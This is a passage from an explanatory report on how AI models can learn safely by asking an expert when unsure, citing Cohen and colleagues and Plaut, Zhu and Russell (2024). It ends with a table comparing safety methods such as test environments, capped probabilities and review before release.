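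Since this sum is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero. The correct model also provably always stays in the credible set with probability at least $1-c/w$. As long as it does, any event that is unlikely enough when the expert acts remains unlikely when the learner acts, even in an environment that never resets after a mistake.

The numerical guarantees are very weak. Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an invented travel agency with three fussy clients and about half a million possible models of the expert. If the models start with equal weight, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, far too large to limit anything in a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee about unlikely events is proportional to the same number and shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the expert. In practice, the learner queried the expert about 487 times per run,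 or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in 20 runs.

The theory also assumes that the candidates include the correct model of the expert, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. It further assumes that somebody can choose a suitable $c$ without knowing $w$. The guarantee about unlikely events requires the environment to respond in the same way whether the learner or the expert acts.

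Instead of using a weighted set of models, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an answer the expert gives to one question is nearly as safe for a similar question. Questions about the safe dose of a drug for an adult and for a child would therefore have to count as very different. They prove that, even with this assumption, a learner must in general either keep asking the expert at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the expert's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the learner can ask less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the expert's.

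A guarantee about the total risk is much stronger than one about the average risk, because a tiny risk per answer adds up over millions of answers. The learner also never needs to see a catastrophe, since it learns only from what the expert does.

This safety requires experts to supply answers instead of verdicts. In GDPval, a demonstration takes as much expert time as 3.7 verdicts. For a question with one right answer, a demonstration therefore takes less time when the pass rate is below about 27%, because a "yes" then takes more than 3.7 verdicts on average. At a pass rate of 1%, 100 verdicts would take 182 hours and a demonstration less than seven. A model that asks when unsure therefore makes good use of an expert's time, because its requests tend to replace verdicts where they are least informative.

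The comparison changes if a program or users can give the verdicts. If a model gave 10 million answers and one in 1,000 questions went to an expert instead, experts would have to write 10,000 demonstrations. That would take about 67,000 hours at GDPval's rate, and some users would wait most of a day for a reply. Collecting verdicts from users costs the company almost nothing, but it exposes those users to risky answers.

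### The methods compared

A company could combine several of these methods. For example, it could look for harmful answers in a test environment, train a blocker on them, and cap how much the released model's probabilities can change.

| Method | What it protects users from | What it needs | What it leaves unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | All answers sampled during training | A checker or simulated user whose verdicts match those in real use | Real users' reactions, and situations missing from the test |
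| Logs | New risky answers during training, but not after release | Recorded probabilities, and an older model that varied its answers | Answers the older model rarely or never gave |
| Conservative exploration | A large fall in average reward | A reliable default, and many ordinary answers for each experiment | Options whose worst case is too costly to try |
| Capped probabilities | Average harm above a chosen level, and sudden jumps in rare answers | A safe model with a large log that records harm | Good answers the safe model almost never gives |
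| Review before release | Harm that a reviewer or blocker recognises in time | A great deal of human labour, or a blocker that the model cannot fool | How users would have judged the blocked answers |
| Asking when unsure | Answers the expert would be very unlikely to give | An expert who can answer during use, and realistic assumptions about that expert | Answers better than the expert's |
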